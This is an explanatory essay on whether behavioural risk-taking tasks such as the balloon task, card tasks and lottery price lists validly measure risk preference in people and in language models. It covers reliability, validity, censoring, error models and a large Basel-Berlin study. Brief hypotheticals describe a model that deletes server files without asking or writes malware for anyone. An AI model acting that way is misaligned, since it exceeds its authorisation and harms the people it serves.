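# The validity of behavioural risk-taking tests for people and for AI models

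## What a risk-taking score is supposed to tell us

A behavioural risk-taking task is a game or a set of choices, usually played for points or small sums of money, that yields a score for risk-taking based on what the respondent does. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART), each pump of a balloon adds money but may burst the balloon, and the score is the mean number of pumps on balloons that didn't burst. In the Columbia Card Task (CCT), gain cards add points, a loss card takes away many points and ends the round, and the score is the number of cards turned. In a lottery task, respondents choose between gambles with stated probabilities and payoffs. Psychologists and economists designed these tasks for people, hoping to explain why some people smoke, gamble or buy volatile shares and others don't. Researchers now also give them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI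 agents. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) uses both the BART and the CCT.

Suppose an evaluator must decide whether a model may run commands on a company's servers. The model has a high BART score of 40 pumps per balloon, while the other candidates stop at about 20. The evaluator needs to know how often the model will produce a harmful output, meaning text or an action that would injure people or breach the model's authorisation, under a stated scoring rule. Predicting this from the BART score would be useful because a balloon game takes minutes, whereas serious harmful outputs are hopefully rare and counting them would mean letting them happen.

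*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offers a toolkit for building risk profiles of models and says that these profiles "can be used to predict model behavior". *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) attributes stable risk-taking "personalities" to models and argues that a cautious or aggressive posture will affect the safety of infrastructure. Both claims could be true, but each needs much more evidence than a risk-taking score.

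### From a pump count to a harm

In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, the measurement theorist Kane recommends stating such an inference as an argument, with every step and its assumptions made explicit, and then asking how plausible each one is. The evaluator's argument has three steps.

The first step in interpreting the score is to infer a stable tendency, that the model pumped a lot because it is inclined to take risks and that it would do so again tomorrow. This inference fails if rewording the instructions changes the score, or if the model chose "pump" because it was listed first. Psychologists call the second problem a response bias, a tendency to favour one end of a scale, one label or one position regardless of the item's content.

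The next step is to use the tendency to predict behaviour in other settings. A model might take risks in a balloon task but be careful with a database. People's risk-taking also varies between settings. *Measuring individual risk preferences*, an IZA World of Labor overview for economists, gives the example of someone who invests conservatively but enjoys risky sports.

The remaining inference, from risky behaviour to harm, can fail in two ways. A coding agent that tries a risky rewrite on a scratch copy takes a risk but harms nobody. Much harm also involves no trade-off between a chance of gain and a chance of loss, as when a model writes malware for anyone who asks or gives a wrong drug dose because of a factual error.

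An evaluator could skip the question of whether the score reflects a real tendency and check, over many models, whether high scorers produce more harmful outputs. If they do, the score is useful even if nobody can say what it measures. But such a finding covers only the sort of model and the sort of harm in the study, whereas establishing a real tendency was meant to give grounds for predicting cases that nobody has tested.

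### Risk as variance and risk as possible harm

Part of the trouble is that "risk" has more than one meaning. According to *Mind the Gap* (Schonberg, Fox and Poldrack, 2010), economists define it by the variability of possible outcomes, while clinicians and laypeople generally mean exposure to loss or harm. *Risk Preference* (Mata, Frey and colleagues, 2018) makes the same distinction between psychology and economics. In psychology, risk preference is a propensity for rewarding activities that carry some potential for loss, such as drug use or crime. In economics, it more often means a tendency to choose options with more variable returns, whether those returns are gains or losses.

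The IZA World of Labor overview illustrates risk in the sense of variance with two gambles. One is an even chance of $100 or nothing, and the other is an even chance of $70 or $20. The averages are $50 and $45, and the standard deviations, which here equal the distance of each payoff from the average, are $50 and $25. Someone who picks the second gamble gives up $5 on average to halve the spread, which economists call risk aversion. The worst that can happen in either gamble is winning less than one might have. *Discriminating Formal Representations of Risk in Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, a neuroscience paper, gives a starker example, an equal chance of gaining $1 million or $2 million, which has a large variance but no outcome that anyone would dread.

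Suppose one model always takes the $100-or-nothing gamble, but when asked to free up disk space on a server, it requests permission before deleting anything. It is high on risk as variance and low on risk as possible harm. Another model always takes the $70-or-$20 gamble, but deletes the files without asking. A lottery score would rank the first model as riskier, which is the wrong order for an evaluator concerned with possible harm.

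The balloon game comes closer to the everyday meaning of risk-taking, because each further pump widens the spread of outcomes and puts more accumulated money at risk. But the player can lose only their own winnings, whereas a model's harmful output hurts someone else.

### Games, questionnaires and counts

*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares three broad ways researchers have measured risk-taking in people. Behavioural tasks are the games and lotteries described above. In self-report measures, which the review calls "propensity" measures, respondents describe their own willingness to take risks, answering questions such as "Are you generally a person who is willing to take risks?" Some questionnaires cover separate areas of life. In the Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale (DOSPERT), for example,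 respondents rate how likely they would be to take various financial, health, recreational, ethical and social risks, such as betting a day's income at the races. In frequency measures, respondents report actual risky activities, such as how many times they had an alcoholic drink in the last seven days. *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* (Asp, Abed and Millroth, 2026) combines nineteen such questions into one scale. Frequency measures usually still rely on what people say about themselves, so a gap between them and self-report measures doesn't show that people act differently from what they say.

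Each approach has a weakness. Self-reports depend on self-knowledge and honesty, and economists distrust them because respondents lose nothing by giving a flattering answer, whereas in a paid game they lose money if they misrepresent their preferences. Frequency counts reflect opportunity as well as appetite, so a person who has a strong taste for gambling but lives nowhere near a casino may have a gambling count of zero. Bagaïni and colleagues point out that behavioural tasks remove that problem by putting everyone in the same situation. However, the tasks cover a narrow range of risks, since most of them resemble investment or gambling and few resemble drinking or driving.

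A language model can play the games and fill in the questionnaires, but it has no personal history from which to report how often it drank in the past week. The closest equivalent to a frequency measure is a record of what the model did over many conversations or agent runs. Those counts also depend on opportunity, because they vary with what users asked for. Unfortunately, this is also the measure closest to what the evaluator wants to know.

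### Reliability and the kinds of validity

Reliability is the extent to which a measure ranks respondents in the same order when someone repeats it or splits it into parts. If Anna pumps the balloon more times than Ben in January, she should do so again in June. Mata and colleagues stress that this concerns rank, not level, so everyone can grow more cautious with age while the order stays the same.

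An unreliable score limits everything else one can do with it. In classical test theory, where measurement errors are random and unrelated to each other, the correlation between two measures cannot exceed √(r₁ × r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are their reliabilities. A score with a reliability of 0.36 therefore has a ceiling of 0.6, even against a perfectly measured outcome. (What such a figure amounts to comes in a moment.)

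Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same thing. For example, people who pump a lot in one test should also turn many cards in another. Criterion validity is how well a score tracks the outcome it should track outside the test, called the criterion. If smoking is the criterion, heavy pumpers should more often be smokers. When researchers measure the criterion later, this is called predictive validity, as when people who pump more at fifteen have more car crashes by twenty. Incremental validity is what a score adds to measures already at hand, such as how much pumps improve a prediction of crashes that already uses age and sex.

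These can come apart. Two games may agree because both reward quick arithmetic, and neither need have anything to do with crashes.

Construct validity, the broadest kind, is the extent to which all the evidence supports the claim that a score measures the property it is named after. For BART, that would mean showing that the number of pumps reflects willingness to take risks and not, say, boredom or a misreading of the rules. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the joint handbook of three American associations for educational research, psychology and educational measurement (AERA, APA and NCME), treats validity as a single concept and the familiar subdivisions as kinds of evidence for it. That seems right, but the older labels are convenient and testers still use them.

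Work on language models often skips this part. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) criticises researchers for reasoning from surface resemblance, such as concluding that a model engages in moral reasoning because it generates text about ethical dilemmas. The paper calls the results "measurement phantoms", regularities in language that researchers mistake for psychological traits. Calling a model a risk-taker because it pumped the balloon forty times is the same kind of inference.

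### What a correlation is worth in a single case

Most of the evidence on these questions consists of correlation coefficients, written r. Researchers compute r by expressing each person's test score and outcome as a number of standard deviations above or below the average, multiplying the two numbers, and averaging the products over everyone. r ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means the score predicts the outcome exactly.

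When the score and the outcome are both measured in standard deviations from average, the best straight-line prediction of the outcome is the correlation, r, times the score. The typical error of that prediction is √(1 − r²) times what it would be without the test. Suppose someone scores two standard deviations above average on the balloon task, which is very high. If r = 0.1, the predicted outcome is 0.2 standard deviations above average, and the error is 99.5 per cent of what it would be without the test. If r = 0.5, the predicted outcome is one standard deviation above average, and the error falls to 87 per cent, so most of the uncertainty remains.

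Mõttus (2022), in *What Correlations Mean for Individual People*, uses a more intuitive method. He divides people into equal thirds on the test and again on the outcome, assumes bell-shaped distributions, and calculates where people in the top third on the test fall on the outcome. The row for a correlation of 0.1 below is midway between his results for 0.05 and 0.15.

| Correlation | Top third of outcome | Middle third | Bottom third |
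|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.1 | about 37% | about 33% | about 29% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 31% | 14% |

Suppose the evaluator has thirty models and sets aside the ten with the highest BART scores. If the scores were unrelated to harm, that group would include 3.3 of the ten most harmful models on average. A correlation of 0.1 would raise the number to 3.7, and a correlation of 0.5 would raise it to about 5.5. These figures are rough because harm rates may well not follow a bell curve. The score is even less informative for models in the middle of the range. Mõttus calculates that, at r = 0.5, a middle scorer has a 38 per cent chance of a middling outcome, which is only slightly better than guessing.

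Small correlations can matter when a decision covers very many people, and Mõttus gives a public-health example in which a correlation of 0.05 is worth acting on. This applies much less to an evaluator deciding about a single AI model. Although the model may hold millions of conversations, the correlation describes differences between models, not between conversations.

Correlations also weaken with each step in a chain. If the score correlates 0.5 with the tendency, the tendency 0.5 with behaviour elsewhere, and that behaviour 0.5 with harm, and nothing else connects them, then the score correlates 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 with harm. If all three correlations were 0.8, which would be extraordinary in psychology, the score would correlate 0.51 with harm.

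An evaluator cannot use a correlation alone to determine how often a model will cause harm. That requires an equation that converts scores into harm rates, estimated from models whose harm rates are known.

### Valid for whom, and for what

AERA, APA and NCME hold that evidence supports a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use, so they reject the general question of whether a test is valid. A user who wants to interpret the scores in a new way has to justify that interpretation. Evidence that a mathematics test places students in the right course does not show that it is fit for judging their teachers. Likewise, evidence that pump counts on BART separate smokers from non-smokers does not show that they are a good way to select pilots.

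The population a test is given to matters as much as the use of its scores. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of the SAT, the American university admissions test, which nobody would use to assess young children because its makers built it for older adolescents. They argue that giving human tests to language models is a far more drastic case of the same mistake. A heart-rate monitor on a robot arm may return a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died. They see two separate problems. Testers estimated the relation between answers and trait on people, and it may not hold for models. Psychologists also abstracted the trait itself from the lives of embodied, social creatures, so it may have no counterpart in a model.

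Their formal version starts from a standard measurement equation:

X = α + λξ + ε

For the balloon task, X is the number of pumps, ξ (the Greek letter xi) the respondent's willingness to take risks, α a baseline, λ the strength with which willingness affects pumps, and ε noise. Measurement invariance holds if respondents with the same ξ have the same distribution of X whichever group they belong to. λ could be well above zero in people but near zero in models, if models pump according to a habit of phrasing or a calculation of the average payoff. If α also differed from one model to the next, the models' scores would still vary, but the variation would have almost nothing to do with willingness to take risks.

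Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and build new ones. Their argument may not support so broad a conclusion. Comparing models with people, for example by calling a model "more reckless than the average adult", requires invariance between the two. An evaluator who only compares models with each other, and who has checked the scores against harmful outputs in models, does not need it. A check made on people cannot replace that check on models. Even a check made on models needs care, because λ may differ between model families, or between last year's models and the one now awaiting a decision.

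## Choosing a task and working out what its score measures

In the evaluator's example, one model pumps the balloon 40 times and the others about 20. Under the usual rules, aiming for 40 pumps earns about 63 per cent more on average than aiming for 20, so the first model may just be better at the game rather than reckless. The same problem arises with the CCT and with two other widely used tasks, the Iowa Gambling Task and the multiple price list. A score on any of these tasks can reflect willingness to take risks, but also knowledge of the odds, skill at arithmetic and carelessness. How well an evaluator can separate these influences depends on the task's rules.

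### The balloon task

Lejuez and colleagues introduced BART in *Evaluation of a behavioral measure of risk taking* (2002), and *Burst Beliefs* (De Groot, 2020) details the rules they used. Each person pumped up 90 balloons on a screen, 30 in each of three colours. Each pump was worth five cents, which the player could keep by clicking "collect" before the balloon burst. The players did not know how the computer decided when a balloon would burst. After each pump, it drew a number, without replacement, from a list that ran from 1 to 8 for orange balloons, 1 to 32 for yellow and 1 to 128 for blue, and the balloon burst if the number was 1. If a blue balloon had survived all earlier pumps, its probability of bursting was therefore 1/128 on the first pump, 1/65 on the 64th and 1 on the 128th.

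Lejuez and colleagues used the blue balloons to study differences between people, because the other two colours leave little room for people to differ. Most later versions have 30 balloons of the blue kind.

Drawing without replacement makes every burst point from 1 to 128 equally likely. Someone who plans k pumps collects the money if the burst point is above k, which has a probability of (128 − k)/128. At five cents a pump, average earnings are 5 × k(128 − k)/128 cents, which is greatest at k = 64. After 63 pumps, one more has 64 chances in 65 of adding five cents and one chance in 65 of losing the money from the first 63, so the 64th pump slightly raises average earnings and the 65th lowers them.

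| Planned pumps | Chance of collecting | Average earnings | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 84% | $0.84 | $0.36 |
| 28 | 78% | $1.09 | $0.58 |
| 40 | 69% | $1.38 | $0.93 |
| 64 | 50% | $1.60 | $1.60 |
| 100 | 22% | $1.09 | $2.07 |

In the original study, people pumped the blue balloons about 28 times on average. Around that number, extra pumps raise both the average winnings and their spread, so a higher score could mean a stronger taste for risk or a better guess about when to stop. Määttänen, Palomäki and colleagues (2025) object to BART for this reason in *Development and Validation of a New Risk-Taking Game*. Taking more risk lowers a player's average earnings only beyond 64 pumps, and few people go that far.

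Since nobody tells players the odds, the score also depends on what they learn. De Groot points out that they start without knowing when balloons tend to burst and gradually form an idea of it, at different speeds. Luck also affects the score, because a player whose first two balloons burst on the fifth and ninth pumps has good reason to stop early on the next one, whatever their attitude to risk. Researchers can make luck more equal by fixing when the balloons burst. Dekkers, Popma and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Taking by Adolescents with Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)*, used one list of 30 burst points for all 180 boys. *Heat stress impacts affective processes and risk-taking behaviour*, which used smaller balloons with a maximum of 64 pumps, fixed the first three bursts at 37, 27 and 32 because early balloons can sway the whole score. This makes players' experiences more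 comparable, but they may still learn different things from them.

Some versions of the balloon task also test memory. *Behavioral and Electrophysiological Arguments in Favor of a Relationship between Impulsivity, Risk-Taking* describes one in which the screen never shows how much money the current balloon has earned, so players have to keep count if they want to know how much is at stake.

The main argument for BART is that it feels like taking a risk. Tension rises as the balloon grows, and the respondent is tempted again at each step. That suits the idea of risk as possible harm, which Lejuez also discusses in *Aligning Data Collection with Multi-dimensional Construct Definitions*. The original study also found that people who pumped more reported more addictive and unsafe behaviour. This may be enough for a researcher who wants a quick screening tool and doesn't mind why it works, but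 showing that one respondent likes risk more than another requires changing the task.

### Burst balloons and pumps stated in advance

A burst balloon also doesn't show how many pumps the player intended to make. If Anna wanted 90 pumps and the balloon burst at 35, the researcher learns only that she was willing to make at least 35. Statisticians call such an observation censored. The standard score leaves out burst balloons, but these are not a random selection. Balloons burst more often when the player aims high, so the score tends to discard the riskiest attempts. Pleskac, Wallsten and colleagues (2008), in *Development of an Automatic Response Mode to Improve the Clinical Utility*, show formally that this biases the score.

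Suppose Anna aims for 30 pumps on half her balloons and 90 on the other half, an average of 60. Balloons with the 30-pump target survive 98 times in 128, and those with the 90-pump target survive 38 times in 128. Her expected score is therefore about (30 × 98 + 90 × 38)/(98 + 38) = 46.8. Ben aims for 50 every time and scores exactly 50, since all his unburst balloons have 50 pumps. Ben therefore looks like the bigger risk-taker, although Anna aims higher on average. Including the burst balloons, with the pumps made before they burst, would rank Anna above Ben in this case, but her score would be about 43 and his about 40, both well below the averages they aimed for.

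Pleskac and colleagues' solution is the automatic-response BART, in which respondents state at the start of each trial how many pumps they want, then watch the balloon inflate until it reaches that size or bursts. The researcher knows the intended number of pumps for every balloon and can average over all of them, as *Examining the reliability and validity of two versions* did with 30 balloons. When Pleskac and colleagues compared the automatic version with the manual one, the automatic version gave unbiased statistics and still predicted substance use.

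They also found that people chose to pump more when told the strategy with the highest average earnings and given full feedback. *Clinical Depression and Punishment Sensitivity on the BART* provides both. Its instructions give the range of burst points and state that 64 is the ideal number if one makes the same number of pumps on every balloon, though it may not be best for any particular balloon. After each trial, participants also see where the balloon would have burst, so they have little left to learn or calculate. But a person who enters 64 may be following advice instead of expressing a taste for risk, and this seems a particular worry with a language model trained to follow instructions. A tester could give the range of burst points and leave out the ideal number, but then skill at arithmetic would affect the score again.

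Stating the number in advance also lengthens the wait between decision and outcome, which De Groot notes could make choices more planned and less impulsive. However, a study of another task with delayed explosions found no effect of the delay on risk-taking.

Researchers can keep the pump-by-pump format in two ways. They can rig the game so that balloons burst only at the last possible pump, except for a few early bursts to keep it credible, but players who see too few bursts may take more risks. Or they can leave the game unchanged and fit a statistical model that treats a burst at pump 35 as meaning the player intended to pump at least 35 times. De Groot reports that such models predict with less bias than those that ignore censoring, provided their assumptions hold, for example that intended pumps follow a bell curve.

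Määttänen and colleagues built a different game, the Helsinki Aiming Task. Players aim at a board where points rise from 1 to 10 towards the right, with a large penalty just beyond the edge. The computer adds a random deviation to every shot, so steadier hands give no advantage. The researcher sees where the player aimed even when the shot lands past the edge, which removes the censoring. But players still have to learn from feedback how widely their shots scatter, and there is still a best place to aim.

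### The Columbia Card Task

Figner and colleagues (2009) designed the CCT to compare risk-taking in the heat of the moment with risk-taking after calm deliberation. In the "hot" version, the player turns over cards one at a time and sees each result. In the "cold" version, the player states how many cards to turn and gets no feedback during the game. Both use 32 face-down cards. Unlike in BART, the player knows the odds. The instructions in Columbia University's *Columbia Card Task* state that the player will know how many gain and loss cards there are and how many points each is worth.

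Take a round with one loss card, a gain of 10 points and a loss of 250. After k gain cards, 32 − k cards remain, and one of them is the loss card. The average value of the next card is

[10 × (31 − k) − 250] / (32 − k) = (60 − 10k) / (32 − k).

On average, turning the first card gains about 1.9 points, the sixth gains about 0.4, the seventh gains exactly zero, and the eighth loses 0.4. A risk-neutral player, who cares only about average points, turns six cards and is indifferent about the seventh. Turning the seventh makes the score more variable without changing its average, so a player who understands the odds and turns it anyway shows a preference for variance.

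The best number of cards to turn varies greatly with the settings of the round. If the gain rises to 30 points and everything else stays the same, the first 23 cards are worth turning. If there are three loss cards and the gain is 10, even the first card loses 14 points on average, so the best choice is to turn none. Researchers can vary the gain, the loss and the number of loss cards separately to see how the player responds to each.

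This is the best reason to choose the CCT, but the advantage is lost if one looks only at the usual score, the average number of cards turned. A player who turns eight cards in each of these three rounds has the same average as one who turns 2, 22 and 0. The first player has ignored the odds and stakes, while the second has followed them closely and stopped a little short of the risk-neutral number wherever there was something to gain, so only the second player's choices look like mild caution.

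The CCT still requires arithmetic, and few people can work out the formula above in their heads. The hot version also has the censoring problem, because a loss card ends the round. Researchers often rig the deck so that the loss card comes late, and De Groot warns that the resulting failure rates frequently differ from those of a fair game. In a fair deck with one loss card, a player who aims for ten cards would hit the loss card in 31 per cent of rounds. A player who hardly ever hits it may reasonably conclude that the stated odds are wrong. The cold version avoids this but lacks the mounting tension that makes the hot version resemble BART.

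### The Iowa Gambling Task

Bechara and colleagues (1994) studied patients with damage to the front of the brain who did well on intelligence tests but made disastrous decisions in life, and wanted a laboratory task that would reveal the problem. The player starts with a loan of $2,000 in play money and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card wins $100 in decks A and B and $50 in C and D, but some cards also carry a loss. Over ten cards, the losses come to $1,250 in A or B and $250 in C or D, so a player who keeps to A or B loses a net $250 and one who keeps to C or D gains $250. The usual score is the number of cards drawn from C and D minus the number from A and B.

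Nobody tells the player any of these figures. A player who chooses deck A early on may just have noticed its bigger wins and not yet seen enough of its losses. De Groot cites studies in which performance on early trials was unrelated to performance on later ones, which suggests that a total over all 100 cards combines two different things. A low total might reflect slow learning, poor memory or a willingness to gamble.

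Even after a player has learned the decks, the score is a poor measure of ordinary differences in attitudes to risk. Deck B wins $100 on nine cards in ten and loses a net $1,150 on the other, for an average of −$25 and a standard deviation of $375. Deck D wins $50 on nine cards in ten and loses a net $200 on the other, for an average of $25 and a standard deviation of $75. Because B has a lower average and more variance, a risk-neutral player and an extremely cautious one should both prefer D. Only a player with a strong liking for variance would keep choosing B. The score also can't distinguish a simple rule like "avoid decks with frequent losses" from guesswork. Losses are rare in B and D and frequent in A and C, so a player who follows this rule and divides the cards equally between B and D scores zero, the same as someone who picks decks at random.

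The CCT separates most of these factors. It gives the odds at the start, so participants don't have to learn them, and it lets the researcher change the size of a loss without changing its probability. The Iowa task is a poor choice for measuring willingness to take risks, but a reasonable one for studying how people learn from delayed punishment, as Bechara and colleagues intended.

### The price list

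A multiple price list is a lottery task with the choices arranged in order, so that one option gradually becomes more attractive. Holt and Laury (2002) used theirs to measure risk aversion and to see whether it grew with the stakes. In the low-stakes version, the safe option pays either $2.00 or $1.60 and the risky option either $3.85 or $0.10. Both options have the same chance of the higher payoff, which rises from 10 per cent in the first of ten rows to 100 per cent in the last, in steps of 10 points. The respondent chooses an option in every row, and the experimenter picks one row at random and pays out the option chosen there.

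If p is the chance of the higher payoff, the safe option is worth 1.60 + 0.40p on average and the risky one 0.10 + 3.75p. These are equal at p = 0.45. The safe option is worth more in row four ($1.76 against $1.60), and the risky one is worth more in row five ($1.98 against $1.80). A risk-neutral person therefore makes four safe choices and switches to the risky option in row five. The score is the number of safe choices, and anything above four indicates risk aversion. The last row is a check on understanding, since the choice is between a certain $2.00 and a certain $3.85.

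With this list, the respondent has nothing to learn and no choice is cut short. The answers translate directly into the economist's idea of risk as variance, because each row shows how much average money the respondent gives up for a narrower spread. This makes the list the cleanest of the four tasks for that purpose. It is less useful for studying possible harm, because the worst outcome is a win of ten cents, and it lacks the temptation of a growing balloon. It is also vulnerable to careless answers.

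### Random answers that look like caution

Someone who flips a coin to choose in every row of Holt and Laury's list will make five safe choices on average. A risk-neutral person makes four, so a researcher would class the coin-flipper as mildly risk-averse, even though the choices were random. This happens because the risky option has the higher average payoff in six of the ten rows.

Other lists are more lopsided. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues, 2022) reproduces one in which the gamble is always an even chance of $300 or nothing, while the sure payment rises from $0 to $190 in steps of $10 over 20 rows. The sure payment equals the gamble's expected value, $150, in row 16. A risk-neutral person therefore gambles in the first 15 rows, is indifferent in row 16 and takes the sure money after that. Someone who answers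 every row at random gambles in ten rows on average, as often as a careful person who would give up the gamble for $100. A risk-neutral person who answers 40 per cent of the rows at random gambles in about 13 rows instead of 15.

The direction of the error depends on the task. In the cold CCT, a player who names a random number from 0 to 32 averages 16 cards, which looks reckless in a round where six is best. In the hot version, a player who flips a coin before each card turns only about one card per round and looks timid. On the automatic BART, random numbers from 1 to 128 average 64.5, more than twice the human average in the original study and almost exactly the ideal strategy. (A language model that always picks the option listed first would produce equally misleading scores.)

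This matters for a long-running dispute over whether people with higher cognitive ability are more willing to take risks. Some studies found that they are, and others found the opposite. Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues suspected that ability affects how many mistakes people make, not their preference for risk. They combined 62 correlations from 30 studies with 18,422 participants, all using gambles with described odds. Overall, the correlation between ability and risk aversion was −0.03 (95 per cent interval −0.08 to 0.02). In tasks where random answers look risk-averse, the average correlation was −0.10, so less able people appeared slightly more cautious. In tasks without this bias, it was 0.02.

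That fits their explanation, but the results from tasks where random answers look risk-seeking do not. Less able people should have appeared bolder in those tasks, giving a positive correlation, yet the average was just 0.01. Their regression does find a clear effect of the tilt, with a coefficient of −0.26, but the paper describes the coding of that variable in two opposite ways, so the simple averages are easier to interpret.

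They also cite two more direct findings. In a sample of 672 Zurich students, those who solved fewer puzzles on a standard reasoning test were more likely to switch back and forth in a price list (correlation −0.21). Andersson and colleagues gave participants two lists with opposite tilts. Those with lower ability made more random choices, and they appeared risk-averse on one list and risk-seeking on the other. A preference can't easily explain that reversal, since the same people completed both lists. Together with the near-zero overall correlation, these findings are good evidence that ability is linked to errors and has little or no link to risk preference, at least for gambles with stated odds.

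Random answers may be common outside universities too. In *The risk elicitation puzzle in a representative sample*, Goossens, Knoef and colleagues (2022) measured the risk aversion of 1,601 members of a Dutch pension fund with three methods. The medians were very different, at 3.11, 5.55 and 0.23 on a scale where zero is risk-neutral. They then simulated 10,000 people with fixed preferences. To reproduce the inconsistency in the real answers, they had to make half the simulated people choose at random on each method.

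This shows that confusion could explain the inconsistency, but not that half the members were confused. In the method with the median of 0.23, people divided €10,000 between an earlier and a later payment, both certain, and researchers inferred risk aversion from how evenly people spread the money. Someone could answer carefully and still get a different result than they did with gambles.

### Separating preference from error and skill

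The simplest remedy is a balanced list. If the sure payments against the $300 gamble ran from $55 to $245 in steps of $10, the gamble would have the higher average in ten rows and the lower average in the other ten. A risk-neutral person would then gamble ten times, and so, on average, would someone who flipped a coin for each answer. But this prevents carelessness from biasing the scores only of people who are risk-neutral. Random answers pull everyone's score towards the middle of the list, and since most people are somewhat risk-averse, the careless ones among them would look bolder than they are. Andersson and colleagues gave each person two lists, one where the gamble had the higher average in most rows and one where it had the lower average in most rows. This doesn't remove the bias, but it can reveal it, because someone with a steady preference should show the same attitude to risk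 on both lists, while a careless person's apparent attitude should change from one to the other.

A researcher can keep skill at arithmetic from affecting the score by offering options with equal average payoffs, such as $50 for certain and a 50% chance of $100. Someone who takes the sure money in most such pairs is probably averse to variance, though the pairs don't show how much they would pay to avoid it.

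The alternative is to estimate error and preference together from the pattern of choices. The simplest model assumes that a respondent answers a share ε of the rows at random and follows their true preference in the rest:

P(gamble) = (1 − ε) × G + ε/2

Here G is 1 in rows where the respondent truly prefers the gamble and 0 where they prefer the sure money. Researchers often describe the preference with a utility function, u(x) = x^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), in which γ is zero for a risk-neutral person and rises with risk aversion. The respondent then values an even chance of $300 or nothing the same as a sure payment of 300 × 0.5^(1/(1 − γ)) dollars, which is $150 when γ = 0 and $75 when γ = 0.5.

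Say Carla gambles in the first ten rows of the 20-row list and takes the sure money in the last ten, while David gambles in ten rows scattered over the whole list. A researcher who only counts gambles would give both a γ of about 0.4. The model gives Carla the same γ with an ε near zero, because a single switch is very unlikely to come from guessing. It gives David an ε near one. His γ could be almost anything, since someone who answers at random reveals no preference, so the researcher should report it as unknown. Some researchers save time by asking only for the row at which the respondent would switch, but this hides the difference between Carla and David.

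Twenty choices are few for estimating two quantities in one person, so it helps to repeat the list or use several lists. The same answers can also give a different γ if the model assumes that people make more mistakes when the options are nearly equal than when one is obviously better, which is probably true.

For BART, a model also has to represent learning. In *Modeling Behavior in a Clinically Diagnostic Sequential Risk-Taking Task*, Wallsten, Pleskac and Lejuez (2005) fitted models in which the player revises their beliefs about the odds from balloon to balloon and reconsiders how many times to pump. Such a model can in principle distinguish a player who stops at 28 pumps because they fear losing the money from one who stops there because they expect balloons to burst at about 30. In practice the two players' records are very similar, so it is easier to tell players the range of burst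 points at the start.

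## Checking that scores repeat and agree with other measures in people

A tester doesn't need to know exactly what a task measures to check whether its scores repeat and agree with other measures of risk-taking. Researchers have run both checks in large samples, and the behavioural tasks did badly on both.

### The Basel-Berlin Risk Study

In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 healthy adults aged 20 to 36 a day of tests in laboratories in Basel and Berlin. Each person completed 39 measures. Nine were scores from eight behavioural tasks, including BART, the CCT and a multiple price list. Another 22 were self-report scales on topics such as investing, gambling, sport, health and impulsiveness. The remaining eight measured how often people did things such as smoking, drinking, using drugs and behaving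 aggressively. Seven of the eight tasks had money at stake. Participants began with a bonus of 15 Swiss francs or 10 euros, and the result of one randomly chosen task could double it or reduce it to zero.

Two measures can correlate just because young men score high on both. Frey and colleagues therefore removed the part of each score that age, sex and study centre could predict, then correlated the remainders.

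The average correlation was 0.08 between behavioural tasks, 0.20 between self-report measures and 0.18 between frequency measures. Across types, tasks correlated on average 0.06 with self-reports and 0.03 with frequency measures, while self-reports correlated 0.13 with frequency measures. None of these correlations is high, but 0.20 is reasonable for self-report scales on topics as different as gambling and boredom. The 0.08 between tasks is a bigger problem, because a person's score on one task barely helps predict their score on another.

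Correlation coefficients capture only straight-line relations, so Frey and colleagues also compared ranks. They ranked everyone on each measure from 1 (most risk-taking) to 1,507 (least), then averaged each person's ranks within each type of measure. The more closely the measures agree, the more widely these averages spread. With perfect agreement, they would range from near 1 for the boldest person to near 1,507 for the most cautious. If the measures had nothing in common, high and low ranks would cancel out and nearly everyone would average about 754.

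Ignoring ties, people's average ranks across nine tasks would have a standard deviation of about 145 if the tasks ranked them at random and about 435 if the tasks agreed perfectly. The actual standard deviation exceeded the one expected at random by only 32 ranks for the tasks, compared with 116 for self-reports and 62 for frequency measures. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the advantage of the self-reports, because slight agreement adds up more over 22 measures than over nine, but the result is consistent with the correlations.

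### A general factor that leaves out the games

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists summarise with a general factor of intelligence, g. Frey and colleagues looked for a counterpart in risk-taking, which they called R. They used a bifactor model, which in its simplest form divides each standardised score into three parts:

score = a × R + b × F + u

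R is a tendency common to all the measures, F is a tendency common to a smaller group of them, such as those about health, and u is whatever remains, including noise. Psychologists call the weights a and b loadings. Because R and F are uncorrelated in the model, the squared loadings are the shares of a measure's variance that R and F explain. For a questionnaire with a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, R would explain 36 per cent of the variance, F would explain 16 per cent, and the remaining 48 per cent would come from u.

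The full model had R and seven specific factors, which together explained 31 per cent of the variance. R accounted for 61 per cent of that, or about 19 per cent of the total. It explained a good deal of the variance in several self-report and frequency measures, but little or none in the behavioural tasks, including BART and the CCT. The only specific factor that several tasks shared was for choices between lotteries. The other six covered health, finance, recreation, impulsivity, traffic and work. When Frey and colleagues refitted the model with a stricter threshold for loadings, 13 measures remained, and none of them was a behavioural task.

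Frey and colleagues conclude that risk preference has a structure like that of intelligence, with a stable general factor and several specific ones. The likeness is limited, because they estimate that g, the general factor in intelligence, explains about half of the variance, while R, the general factor in risk preference, explains 19 per cent. g is also derived from people's performance on tests, and R leaves out that kind of evidence. R might be better described as a general tendency to report taking risks.

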